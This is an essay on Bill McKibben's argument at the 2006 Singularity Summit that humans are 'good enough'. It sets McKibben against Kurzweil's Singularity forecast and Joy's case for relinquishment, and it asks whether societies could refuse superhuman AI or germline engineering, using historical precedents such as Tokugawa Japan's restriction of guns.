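# Bill McKibben's case against the Singularity at the 2006 Singularity Summit

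## The summit, the speaker and the talk "Being good enough"

On 13 May 2006, the American environmentalist Bill McKibben gave a talk called "Being good enough" at the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day conference at Stanford University about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. The keynote speaker was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who forecast such machines within a few decades and looked forward to merging with them. McKibben opposed this future. In his book *Enough* (2003), he had argued that societies should and could refuse both superhuman machines and the re-engineering of human beings. His dispute with Kurzweil is therefore about both whether human life needs such improvement and whether anybody could stop it.

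### Kurzweil's forecast and Joy's alarm

Kurzweil set out his forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Intelligence greater than human drives this change. The organisers quoted his timetable in their press release for the summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test (hold a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) by 2029, and that civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. In the book he put the Singularity itself at 2045.

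Dick Lepre, who wrote about macroeconomics and reported on the summit for Daily Kos, reduced the reasoning to three steps. Brain scanning improves until, in about twenty years, researchers understand the brain's mechanisms. Computer hardware keeps getting faster in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The theory and software of artificial intelligence also advance. The result is a computer that thinks as well as a person and more than a billion times as fast.

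Many who accepted the general idea expected it to take longer. According to Lepre, Kurzweil answered them with the example of the Human Genome Project. The project had finished 1 per cent of its work halfway through its planned fifteen years, and it finished the rest in about five more. (Lepre warned that the figures might be slightly off.) Anything that doubles every year goes from 1 per cent to 100 per cent in under seven years, so slow early progress is weak evidence of a late finish. But people could measure the genome project's progress towards a defined end, and there is no such agreed measure for human-level thought.

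The idea was older than Kurzweil's book. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), written by an attendee, traced it to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, the statistician I. J. Good and, above all, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. The summit's printed programme gave a definition closer to Vinge's than to Kurzweil's: an "event horizon" beyond which present models of the future stop giving reliable answers, because of an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A machine with such an intellect would be a superhuman AI. Kurzweil's definition is about what happens to people rather than the limits of prediction. He expected changes to the human life cycle, death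 and "the concepts that we rely on to give meaning to our lives". McKibben's objection bears on this part of the forecast.

Kurzweil expected people to change along with their machines. Radical enhancement means changing human bodies or minds well beyond the present human range, by genetic engineering or by merging with machines. Transhumanists think such enhancement is desirable and that people should be free to pursue it.

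The best-known call to stop came from inside the computer industry. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000, and dated his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. All three could produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or malicious act might spread without limit. They also required knowledge more than rare materials or big installations, which put them within reach of small groups, unlike nuclear weapons. Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous, and with it the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His argument was based on danger, so a person could accept it and still think that radical enhancement would be good if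 it were safe.

### McKibben before Stanford

McKibben came to the subject from climate change. *The End of Nature* (1989) was one of the first books to explain global warming to a general readership. It was translated into about twenty languages, and Science Musings' *When is enough enough?* (2007) described it as perhaps the most effective call to environmental action since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003) is mainly about human genetic engineering, especially changes to embryos that later generations would inherit, but it also covers robotics and nanotechnology. When he took the book to a conference in Aspen in June 2003, The Aspen Times' *McKibben explores horrors of 'post-human' society* described it as a book about the wonderful opportunities and creepy possibilities of human genetic engineering.

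In Center for Genetics and Society's *Bill McKibben interviewed by Marcy Darnovsky*, McKibben discussed climate change and human biotechnology as parts of one process, the technological transformation of the natural world, including people. He thought about both in terms of thresholds. He told Cloer, in *When More Is Less*, that people need a reasonable definition of "the enough point". *The challenge to environmentalism* (McKibben, 2008) opens with the idea that a thing can change its meaning once it grows past a certain size, as war did with the atom bomb.

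He and Kurzweil had already aired this disagreement in public before *Enough* came out. On 19 November 2001, they were on a panel at Washington National Cathedral with Joy and with Anne Foerst, whose work combined theology and artificial intelligence. The journalist Judy Woodruff interviewed the panelists about the danger of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

Kurzweil (2001) answered McKibben by name in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?* He quoted McKibben's call to consider a world that has "enough wealth and enough technological capability, and should not pursue more". Kurzweil replied that if a reliable futurist had told people in the eighteenth century about the world wars and about weapons able to kill all mammalian life, they might well have chosen to stop there. Life expectancy, he argued, would then have stayed at about 35, and most people would have gone on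 living with poverty, disease and heavy labour. "This basic equation has not changed," he said, since cancer and poverty remained and new treatments were close.

The reply assumes that 2001 compares with the future as the eighteenth century compares with 2001, which anyone who believes the world now has enough will deny. Kurzweil separately objected that only a totalitarian government could enforce such a choice, and this objection would hold even if McKibben were right about what is enough. He proposed a federal research programme on defences against the dangers themselves, with a budget equal to those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

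At Woodruff's panel, the two men also disagreed sharply about the worth of a "post-biological" world. Kurzweil said that freeing the mind from its physical limits was the necessary next step in evolution and, given the cathedral setting, also called it an essential spiritual quest. He expected that by 2030 nobody would be able to walk into a room and put the humans on the left and the machines on the right.

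### The summit

The argument continued four and a half years later at the Singularity Summit in Stanford Memorial Auditorium. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree programme on people and computers, hosted the event. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* credited the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as the principal driving force. The institute, a small research body that wanted to make sure advanced AI would be beneficial, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's archive page for the conference series, *Singularity Summit*, lists the series' founders as the institute, Kurzweil and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a biotechnology company and a design studio co-sponsored the summit. Thiel moderated with Tyler Emerson, the institute's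 director.

Admission was free with a reservation. The hall held about 1,800 people, according to the notice that michaelroyames (2006) posted on the events site Upcoming, and there was a waiting list.

The talks below follow the order in *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index that volunteers later used to transcribe the recordings. This is probably the order in which they were given, since a recollection in Science and Reason also places Hofstadter second.

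| Speaker | Known in 2006 as | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | author of *The Singularity Is Near* | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? |
| Douglas Hofstadter | cognitive scientist, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario |
| Nick Bostrom | philosopher | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks |
| Sebastian Thrun | director of Stanford's AI laboratory | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars |
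| Cory Doctorow | science-fiction novelist | Singularity or Dark Age? |
| K. Eric Drexler | nanotechnology pioneer | Productive Nanosystems: Toward a Super-Exponential Threshold in Physical Technology |
| Max More | futurist | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom? |
| Christine Peterson | nanotechnology pioneer | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity |
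| John Smart | president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation | Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | research fellow of the Singularity Institute | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion |
| Bill McKibben | author | Being good enough |
| Ray Kurzweil | (second appearance) | Follow up |

If the order is right, McKibben was the last guest to speak before Kurzweil returned to the stage. The title of Kurzweil's second appearance does not show whether he used it to answer McKibben.

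McKibben seems to have been a late addition. The Upcoming notice of 10 April lists thirteen names but not his. Three days later the organisers' press release announced, in a separate sentence after the other speakers, that he would take part from Maine by Teleportec, a two-way system that shows a remote speaker life-size and in three dimensions. This suggests he was added around 10 to 13 April, though the notice may have been copied from an older version of the summit's website. The organisers gave no reason for inviting him. But in the same release Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program promised a range of thinkers on a prospect that some people work to hasten and others consider unlikely, "or even dangerous and undesirable", and McKibben was the obvious person to argue the last of those views.

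Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, looked among the coming speakers for someone who would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines, and found nobody. McKibben, he wrote, wanted a total prohibition of all the radical new technologies (Hibbard, 2006, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*). Hibbard's message is dated 10 May, three days before the talk, so it is evidence of McKibben's reputation but not of what he went on to say.

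### What survives of the talk

MIRI's archive has McKibben's talk as an audio file without a transcript, and nobody appears to have transcribed it elsewhere. In May 2007, Doctorow wrote on Boing Boing that the Singularity Institute had also put full video of the summit online. MIRI offers a transcript of Yudkowsky's talk, and a volunteer project transcribed Bostrom's, which appeared as Bostrom (2007), in *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*.

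The organisers' advance press release gives nine speakers a question each to address (for Doctorow, whether technology will serve people or control them), but gives McKibben none. Hibbard mentioned reading speakers' statements on the summit's website, so McKibben may have supplied one. Neither Lepre nor Science and Reason mentioned his talk in their write-ups of the day. Science and Reason did link to two series of blog posts from the event, one on a site called Responsible Nanotechnology and one by Kurzweil's publicist. These are the most likely places to find a summary by someone who heard him. Without one, the written record of the talk consists of its title, its date and its probable place in the running order. His argument therefore has to come from *Enough* and what he published later.

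In 2015 syntheticzero's blog post *@billmckibben vs the Cult of the Singularity* reproduced a passage by McKibben. McKibben quotes two enthusiasts for enhancement, Gregory Stock and James Hughes, on the deeper thoughts that re-engineered minds will think, and compares them to people chatting in the car park after a rock concert. He also discusses the Princeton geneticist Lee Silver, whose *Remaking Eden* (1997) ends by imagining immortals as far above present humans as humans are above primitive worms. These beings spend their endless lives on three questions: where the universe came from, why there is something rather than nothing, and what conscious existence means. McKibben says he finds all three "profoundly uninteresting" next to questions such as how someone is feeling and whether they could use a hand.

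The blogger linked to a post about *Technê*, the eighth book from Dark Mountain, a network of writers and artists sceptical of industrial civilisation. On Dark Mountain's *Issue 8* page, the editors date the book to autumn 2015 and their post about it to 20 October. McKibben's contribution is an essay titled "Being good enough". *Technê and Technology* (2015), a review in Bella Caledonia, describes it as an essay on community, spiritual tradition and the human ability to set limits on desire, in which he calls the stakes "nothing more and nothing less than the future of human meaning".

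So the Silver passage almost certainly comes from that essay, which may well be the Stanford talk in print. The two share a title, and the essay sounds spoken. McKibben asks forgiveness for a rude remark, says "with all due respect", and announces that he is ending his defence of the present world. The books he attacks were also current in 2006 and rather old by 2015. But the essay appeared nine years after the talk, writers reuse good titles, and neither the blogger nor the reviewer mentions Stanford. Comparing the essay with the recording would settle the matter. Without that comparison, the passage is reliable evidence only of what McKibben was willing to publish in 2015.

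## Why McKibben says humans are good enough

One listener's account of the Stanford talk survives in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, which quotes a live blog by an unnamed writer who claimed to know most of the leading futurists and disliked what McKibben had to say. According to the blogger, McKibben mainly attacked "immortalists", telling them to aim to live rather than to live forever. He also said that people were less happy than fifty years earlier, and that the technologists' answer was always "more is better". The paraphrase is short and hostile, but all of these themes are also in *Enough*, so the talk probably drew on the book.

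McKibben did not write his argument out in numbered steps. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Much of the meaning of a human life comes from limits, effort and mortality.
2. Radical enhancement and superhuman machines remove those limits.
3. People in rich societies already have enough wealth and ability to live well.
4. So the next step would destroy more than it adds.

Joy argues for relinquishment because the technologies are dangerous, whereas McKibben's argument would apply even if every machine and altered gene worked as its designers intended. The order here roughly follows the book. Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for McKibben Introduction, Chapters 1 and 2* place the discussion of limits at page 103, the claim that "we are OK" at page 113 and the case against immortality at page 156.

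### The marathon runner

McKibben's favourite example of effort is running. In *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, an article for The Guardian, McKibben (2003) described a marathon he ran in Ottawa after training for months to finish in three hours and twenty minutes. He called the target arbitrary and not especially fast, but it would get a 41-year-old into the Boston marathon, and it was at the limit of what he could do. He ran mile after mile at a pace of seven and a half minutes each. By about mile 23 he knew that his training had worked but would not get him to the finish by itself, and from there the race was increasingly a test of will. A newspaper review on Macmillan's page for his book *Enough* also mentions the striving of a marathon runner among his examples of what makes people human.

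Suppose a doctor had offered McKibben a drug that would take twenty minutes off his race time. He would have finished in about three hours, but he had no particular need to be at the finish line. He wanted to find out whether he could get there in 3:20 with the body and training he had, and the drug would have prevented that. McKibben made the same point about speed in his 2023 newsletter *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, writing that if covering the distance quickly were the goal, "you could just drive a car".

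The marathon example works because runners choose the obstacle. Most of medicine is different, since people don't value an operation more when the surgeon makes it harder than necessary. McKibben extends the point to art and chess. He wrote in the newsletter that people lose themselves in these activities when they are at the limit of their ability, even if they aren't good at them.

But if that is right, the second premise is doubtful. A runner with engineered lungs would still have a limit, only further out. She could aim for a two-hour marathon and suffer just as much at mile 23.

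One of two possible replies in *Enough* is about whether an enhanced person's achievements are her own. McKibben imagines a sixteen-year-old whose parents bought genetic changes for her before birth. She is happy without knowing why, and cannot tell whether she is falling in love or an artificial chromosome is raising her serotonin. If her parents paid for intelligence too, she cannot be sure that even her questions are her own. But an ordinary girl's serotonin also depends on genes she never chose, and McKibben did nothing to earn his lungs. The difference must be that nobody selected those genes for a purpose. His wording ("purchased code", "the corporate product") suggests that deliberate selection is what bothers him. That is a good reason to object to parents designing children, but a much weaker reason to stop an adult from choosing an enhancement for herself.

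The other reply is that enhanced people would become obsolete. Margaret Atwood, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, described McKibben's picture of an arms race between parents, in which each generation of babies needs newer improvements than the last and is out of date before it turns twenty-one. Machines would then overtake all of them. Gunning (2003), in a review also titled *Enough*, quotes McKibben's observation that genetic engineers are working to add IQ while robotics engineers are working to make sure that machines surpass people anyway. McKibben asks, "What, in other words, are we being enhanced for?" This reply applies to the runner with engineered lungs because, although she would have a limit to strive against, nobody would need her to reach it.

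Kurzweil rejected this approach. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he called opposition to any change in what it means to be human "fundamentalist humanism." He held that the essence of being human is the ability to reach beyond limits, not the limits themselves. On this view, a person who merges with a machine is reaching beyond limits, as people did when they invented writing or vaccines.

McKibben answered in the 2023 newsletter that beavers and bees build things too, and that humans are the animal that can decide not to do something it is capable of doing. Each man treats a different human capacity as the essential one, and neither choice settles much, because a capacity can be distinctively human without being a good guide to what people should do next. The word "fundamentalist" is also unfair to McKibben in one respect, because he does not oppose every change to the human body.

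### Cures and longer lives

A cure for a fatal disease is a hard case for anyone who values limits. McKibben's position depends on a distinction between two kinds of genetic treatment. Somatic gene therapy changes cells in the body of an existing patient, and the changes die with that patient. Germline engineering changes an embryo, so the changes pass to all its descendants. McKibben accepts the former and rejects the latter. According to Atwood, he also accepts plastic surgery, hormones and vitamin pills. For inherited diseases he recommends that parents at risk use in vitro fertilisation and implant an embryo without the faulty gene. (Atwood calls this somatic gene therapy as well, but it alters no genes at all.)

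McKibben would cure the patient, but he draws his line more by the method of treatment than by its purpose. He allows cosmetic surgery, which is an enhancement, but not the correction of a fatal mutation in an embryo, which is a repair. He can answer that embryo selection makes such repairs unnecessary. That is true for most families, but not for a couple who both have cystic fibrosis, since all their embryos would inherit the disease. The practical argument for his line is that a clinic able to rewrite an embryo's genes for one purpose could do it for any other. This is a reason for caution about germline engineering, but it is unrelated to his argument about limits and meaning.

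A doubled lifespan is harder still. McKibben argues against immortality in *Passing On*, a Creative Nonfiction essay he adapted from *Enough*. If life never ended, he argues, all moments would be equal and there would be no right time for anything. Parents could no longer make the sacrifice he most admires, which is raising a child they know will supplant them. Fight Aging!'s *Healthy Life Extension Versus Living Forever* (2004) reported another argument from the book, that nobody would have a deadline for a life's work. It replied that few transhumanists expected to live forever. Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of life extension, talked about a few extra centuries.

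This is a good reply, because all three of McKibben's reasons depend on life having no end. A woman who lives to 160 still has a deadline, and her children can still outlive her. But McKibben also thinks the good things in life depend on its "approximate shape", which may survive a gradual lengthening but not the loss of its outer limit of "120 years at best". He would therefore welcome more people reaching 100 but refuse to let them reach 160. The past rise in life expectancy does not count against his view, since it came largely from fewer children dying and left the maximum lifespan about the same. However, he gives no argument for stopping at 120 apart from the ones about living forever.

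A remark that McKibben quotes from an opponent contains a better argument. Michael West, who ran the cloning company Advanced Cell Technology, admitted that longer lives would strain the world's resources, and proposed to "limit new entrants to the human race". If the living stay on, fewer people get a chance to live, which is a real loss whether people live to 160 or forever. McKibben treats the remark mainly as a sign of selfishness ("Me, mine"), but West was speaking of people who enjoy being alive and who love and are loved, and it is natural for them to want more time.

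### Enough, and the people who do not have it

McKibben supports his claim that rich societies have enough with evidence that further wealth has not made people happier. In *Passing On* he wrote that the average American had half as many close friends as fifty years before, and ate with friends, family and neighbours half as often as a generation before. The live blogger at Stanford complained that he was confusing correlation with cause. That is fair if McKibben meant that technology made people unhappy, but his argument requires only that more technology is unlikely to supply what he thinks people lack, which is one another's company.

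Kurzweil objected in 2001 that cancer and poverty remained. Atwood's review contrasts Oliver Twist, who asks for more because he is starving, with the gangster in the film *Key Largo*, who asks for more when he already has more than he can use. McKibben's complaint is about people like the gangster, and his premise does not cover poor countries. But a rich country also has many people with incurable diseases, and they are in Oliver's position however much money their neighbours have. The Humanist's *Can Humanism Survive the Coming Transhumanist Revolution?* (2014) took McKibben to favour a halt to progress and replied that this "would actually be awful". He favours something narrower, since he does not object to ordinary medical research.

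McKibben addressed the objection in the 2023 newsletter. Supporters of AI often mention protein folding, because AI worked out the shapes of proteins far faster than laboratory experiments could, which should speed up the search for drugs. McKibben conceded that if ordinary science took a generation or two longer, some people would die waiting. But he wrote that the Sun will last for billions of years, and that "erring on the side of avoiding extinction seems mathematically sound".

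The mathematics is less obvious than he suggests. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a twenty-five-year delay would mean 150 million more deaths. On these figures, McKibben's conclusion holds only if the risk is higher than about 1.9 per cent, or if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, as his remark about the Sun implies. Either way, he is relying on Joy's argument from extinction, which gives no reason to refuse a safe drug or enhancement.

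### The reversal test

McKibben's conclusion that the next step would do more harm than good is the sort of judgement that two philosophers proposed to check in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). The paper appeared in July 2006, two months after the summit, where Nick Bostrom had also spoken. It concerns status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In one of its examples, a survey asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with very reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. Of that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep the service they had.

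The test applies to anyone who thinks that a small change in either direction to some trait, such as average intelligence, would make things worse overall. That person believes the trait's present value is a local optimum. Few of the possible values are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if people happened to be at one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the person owes an explanation, and that without one, status quo bias is a likely cause of the belief.

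LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies the test to lifespan. McKibben does not want the maximum raised far above 120 years, and presumably he does not want it lowered to 60 either, so he needs a reason to think 120 is about right. Bostrom and Ord discuss several possible reasons, including that evolution has already tuned the trait and that changing it would be too disruptive. McKibben's remark about the shape of a human life is a cultural version of the evolutionary reason, because families, religions and stories have grown up around lives of roughly the present length. Atwood adds that without endings there would be no stories to tell. Bostrom and Ord would probably reply that culture can adapt again, and that a temporary disruption would bring permanent benefits.

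McKibben has a better reply, based on a point that Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. The test is less decisive for very large changes, because it is no great coincidence if the best value lies somewhere within a wide range. McKibben opposes only large changes and has accepted a gradual lengthening of life, so he need not believe that the present value is perfect. But many small steps add up to a large one. If each extra year passes the test, people will eventually live to 160, and McKibben has to say which year was the mistake. He has a clear threshold for immortality, since a life either ends or does not, and a fairly clear one for machines, at the point where they outdo the best human minds. He has no threshold for longer but finite lives or for moderate increases in intelligence.

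Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test is a problem for McKibben's distinction between repair and enhancement. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and doctors offer a somatic gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Almost everyone would take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless somebody intervenes. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water, yet the result is the same as if people who had never been poisoned had taken the therapy as an enhancement. McKibben would have to call the treatment a repair at the start and an enhancement at the end, although nobody has done anything more to the patients. He could accept the small increase and object only to large ones, but then he would be relying on size again instead of the distinction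 between repair and enhancement.

Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen music, humour or poetry. This bears on McKibben's dismissal of Lee Silver's immortals and their three cosmic questions. The passage that syntheticzero reproduced goes back to *Enough*, where McKibben asked, as Atwood quotes it, "but for this we trade our humanity?" It is a fair criticism of Silver, who claimed to know what such minds would think about and came up with something dull, but it tells us little about what they would care about. The unknown could just as well be bad, though, and Bostrom and Ord accept that uncertainty favours the present if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

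### From *Enough* to chatbots

In *Falter* (2019), McKibben brought climate change, genetic engineering and AI together as threats to the human game, his term for all human culture and activity. The game has no final goal, so the point is to keep it going and to keep it human. This is the marathon argument applied to the species, since going faster is no advantage when there is no finish line.

In the 2023 newsletter, McKibben applied the argument to chatbots. "Humans are good enough," he wrote. "We don't require improvement." The journalist Ezra Klein had remarked that an image generator let him make pictures he could not draw, and McKibben replied that making art easier reduces the pleasure of it. The other benefit people often claim for AI is help with climate change. McKibben said that engineers had already made solar and wind power the cheapest on earth, but that people lacked the compassion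 to install them quickly. He supported an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

McKibben (2026) returned to meaning at more length in *A human environmentalism*, published on 6 October, writing that AI "takes much of the meaning out of being human" because people have been defined by their limitations and their struggles against them. His deliberately trivial example was that chatbots had been producing imitation New Yorker cartoons, complete with the signatures of real cartoonists. Jason Adam Katzenstein, one of the magazine's cartoonists, saw an attempt to make cartoonists obsolete because they cost money and take time. McKibben agreed, but he was more troubled that something other than people was taking over a delightful corner of human life. He wrote that "The point is the doing", and he always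 declined his email program's offers to write his letters, even though he could have sent more that way.

His more serious example was a joint letter from prominent mathematicians about the use of AI to solve their problems. Years of training used to produce answers, they wrote, along with understanding and the ability to ask new questions. Now that AI systems can produce the answers directly, the answers no longer come with that understanding or ability.

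The marathon is an awkward precedent for McKibben's argument, because people still run marathons even though cars have been faster than runners for more than a century. A machine can therefore be much better at something without spoiling it for the people who do it. But runners never depended on anybody needing them to cover 26 miles. Cartoonists lived by selling cartoons, and universities trained mathematicians partly because somebody wanted the answers. If machines supply both the cartoons and the answers, some people will carry on for pleasure, as runners do, but the salaries and the years of training may disappear. This makes McKibben's second premise more convincing for work than for sport. The premise also becomes partly a claim about who pays for the work, and a society could decide to keep paying.

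McKibben no longer puts meaning first. The essay begins with pollution from data centres, lost jobs and the chance that AI will kill most or all people, which he says are good enough reasons to pull the plug. He then turns to the loss of meaning, which he calls "a sadness beneath the fear". He describes the place of lost wildness in his case against climate change the same way. The next day, Common Dreams republished the essay as *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning*, with a summary that calls for people to set technology in service to humanity or put it in a box, "if that is still possible".

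## Whether a society can refuse superhuman technology

Someone could agree with McKibben that humans are good enough and still think his argument pointless, in the belief that the technologies will arrive whatever anyone decides. Atwood remarked in The New York Review of Books that talk of inevitability tends to start when investors see a chance to profit. That is a reason to distrust the people who make the claim, but they could still be right.

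The best case that a society cannot refuse superhuman technology rests on incentives rather than any law of history. Each improvement in AI or genetic engineering can earn money long before anything superhuman exists, so companies have a reason to take the next step. Many companies and governments are able to take it, and any that stops has to worry that a rival will continue and gain the advantage. If even one of them built a superhuman AI, everyone would have to live with it. A PopMatters reviewer raised much of this against McKibben's book *Enough*, arguing that entrepreneurs would sell whatever they could produce, on the black market if necessary, and that the book's "we" seemed to mean Americans, who had no monopoly on the research.

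Whether a society can refuse superhuman technology depends a good deal on how many organisations could build it. Suppose that twenty organisations could build a superhuman AI, and that each has a 99 per cent chance of holding back in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty hold back for ten years is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. With only two organisations, it is about 82 per cent. An agreement with inspections would improve these odds, because the organisations would no longer be deciding independently.

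How competitors could stop racing also depends on why they race. If each most wants to be the only one with the technology, a promise to stop is unreliable unless somebody can enforce it. If each would prefer that nobody built it, and builds it only for fear of the others, good evidence that the others have stopped would be enough for it to stop too.

### What McKibben would refuse, and who would decide

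McKibben dealt with the inevitability claim in the fourth chapter of *Enough*, "Is Enough Possible?" He mainly replied that people don't have to use a technology just because somebody has invented it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, he conceded that nanotechnology and robotics might one day end material want, but thought them too dangerous to pursue. In genetics, he would keep ordinary medicine but refuse germline engineering.

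He still drew that line in 2019, at a public discussion in Berkeley transcribed in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Climate Crisis, Designer Babies, Our Common Future*. He wanted people to debate germline engineering before it changed the world, not afterwards, as had happened with the climate. The comparison is not very encouraging, because McKibben published his climate warning in good time, in 1989, and by his own account people then went "full speed ahead".

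Germline engineering is the easier of McKibben's two targets to refuse, because it involves a definite act, implanting an altered embryo, that a law can forbid. A ban could also work even if some people broke it. A rogue scientist might produce a few altered children, as He Jiankui did in China in 2018, but the human species would stay as it was. Neither point holds for superhuman AI, because companies may approach it in many small steps and only one of them has to reach it.

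McKibben thought the decision should be made through politics. Oregon State University's *Thinking Critically About Technology*, the course handout on the book, indicates that he did not want to leave it to scientists and engineers, or to doctors and bioethicists. Reason's *Enough Already*, a hostile review, replied that birth, disease and death are personal questions on which nobody should vote. McKibben had called the genetic technologies "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", since an engineered child has no say in the design. Whether or not the reviewer was right about genes, the argument does not work for superhuman AI, because no individual can decline to live in a world that contains one, so the choice is collective even if nobody votes on it.

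### The precedents in *Enough*

F. Chessa's review in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* lists three case studies of successful resistance from McKibben's book: Japan's outlawing of gunpowder weapons in the early 1600s, China's withdrawal from the sea in 1424, and the present-day Amish. Atwood's review adds the atomic bomb, and Spirituality & Practice adds nonviolence and the wilderness movement as examples of setting boundaries.

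Japan is the most useful case because it involves a weapon, and rivals have the strongest reasons to want weapons. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and armies used them on a large scale in the civil wars of the following decades. After the Tokugawa family won those wars and took power in 1603, its government, the shogunate, licensed gunsmiths and ordered few guns from them. Guards at highway checkpoints searched for guns being carried into the capital, Edo. Japan largely stopped using guns on a large scale and developing them further, but "outlawing" is too strong a word, because the shogunate kept arsenals and farmers had guns for driving animals off their crops.

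The restriction lasted more than two centuries and ended because of outsiders who had never accepted it. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry led an American squadron into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate and its domestic rivals hurried to buy modern Western weapons, and the shogunate fell in 1868.

So a society can give up a useful technology, and for much longer than most AI forecasts cover. But the shogunate had beaten its rivals at home before it restricted guns, and the sea kept foreign rivals away. Once a rival with better weapons could reach Japan, the policy collapsed within about fifteen years, as we would expect if the inevitability claim were true.

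Japan's rulers also had something to gain from refusing guns. Reason quotes McKibben as saying that the samurai thought guns crude and disliked that "any peasant could use one". The reviewer took this as proof that the masters had refused guns on the peasants' behalf in order to stay masters. It also makes the example harder for McKibben to apply to AI, because the companies that could stop AI development today expect to profit from it, whereas guns threatened the people who had the power to stop them in Japan.

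Secrecy further weakens the comparison with AI. A few hidden matchlocks could not have overthrown the shogunate, and an arsenal large enough to do so would have been hard to hide because it would have needed many smiths and a lot of iron and powder. If forecasts like Kurzweil's are right, a single hidden AI project could be enough to overthrow a government.

McKibben's Chinese example concerns exploration and trade. Between 1405 and the early 1430s, the admiral Zheng He led seven voyages as far as Arabia and East Africa, with some 300 ships and nearly 30,000 men. Later rulers burned the fleet, destroyed the records and, by McKibben's account, made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. McKibben wrote that "a great people turned its back on a promising technology". The reviewer objected that the emperors, not the people, had made the decision. Even the emperors differed,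 as one stopped the voyages in 1424 and his successor sent out another a few years later.

Of the three, only the Amish refuse technology without an autocrat. Their communities accept or reject each new device according to its likely effect on their shared life. However, they live inside a country that has adopted nearly everything they reject, and members can leave. *Reason* concluded that the rest of society should be as free to accept new technology as the Amish are to refuse it. That is reasonable for most devices, because a neighbour's tractor does little harm to an Amish farm. It fails when one group's choice decides the matter for everyone else, as the choice to build a superhuman AI would.

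Countries have shown another kind of restraint with the atomic bomb, which several have built but none has used in war since 1945. The comparison with AI is limited, because a bomb can be stored unused, while a company that has built an AI earns its money by running it.

McKibben can point to historical cases of long refusals under autocrats and voluntary ones within small communities. The Christian Science Monitor reported his admission that only authoritarian governments had come close to holding back progress. None of his cases involved rival powers jointly giving up something that each wanted and could build.

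### Kurzweil's objections

Kurzweil had made his practical objections before *Enough* appeared, at first in reply to Joy's call for relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that banning a broad field would push the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation, and leave less responsible people, such as terrorists, with a monopoly on the dangerous knowledge. He repeated the argument at the Washington panel with McKibben in November 2001. The theologian Anne Foerst made it there too, according to an audience member's notes in 2natures' *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century* (2002).

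The objection is strongest for biology, where a small laboratory may be enough. Frontier AI development is harder to hide because it requires enormous data centres. McKibben has quoted a BloombergNEF forecast that the gas burned to power American data centres will rise by 15 billion cubic feet a day in the decade to 2035. That is more than any country now uses except China, Russia, Iran and the United States. One secret project would need far less than the whole industry. Still, a ban could slow secret work, even if it left that work unregulated, because researchers would have trouble getting chips, electricity and colleagues.

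This advantage might not last. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 32 in ten years and about 1,000 in twenty. A limit on large data centres would then cover fewer and fewer dangerous projects unless governments tightened it or also restricted chips and research.

Kurzweil's other objection was economic. He wrote that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", and he told the 2001 audience that more intelligent software was "an inescapable economic imperative" for firms of every size. This argument is persuasive for a company or country that stops alone. If all of them stopped together, none would fall behind, though everybody would miss out on the gains. How much that loss matters depends on whether people already have enough, which is part of the dispute about McKibben's premises.

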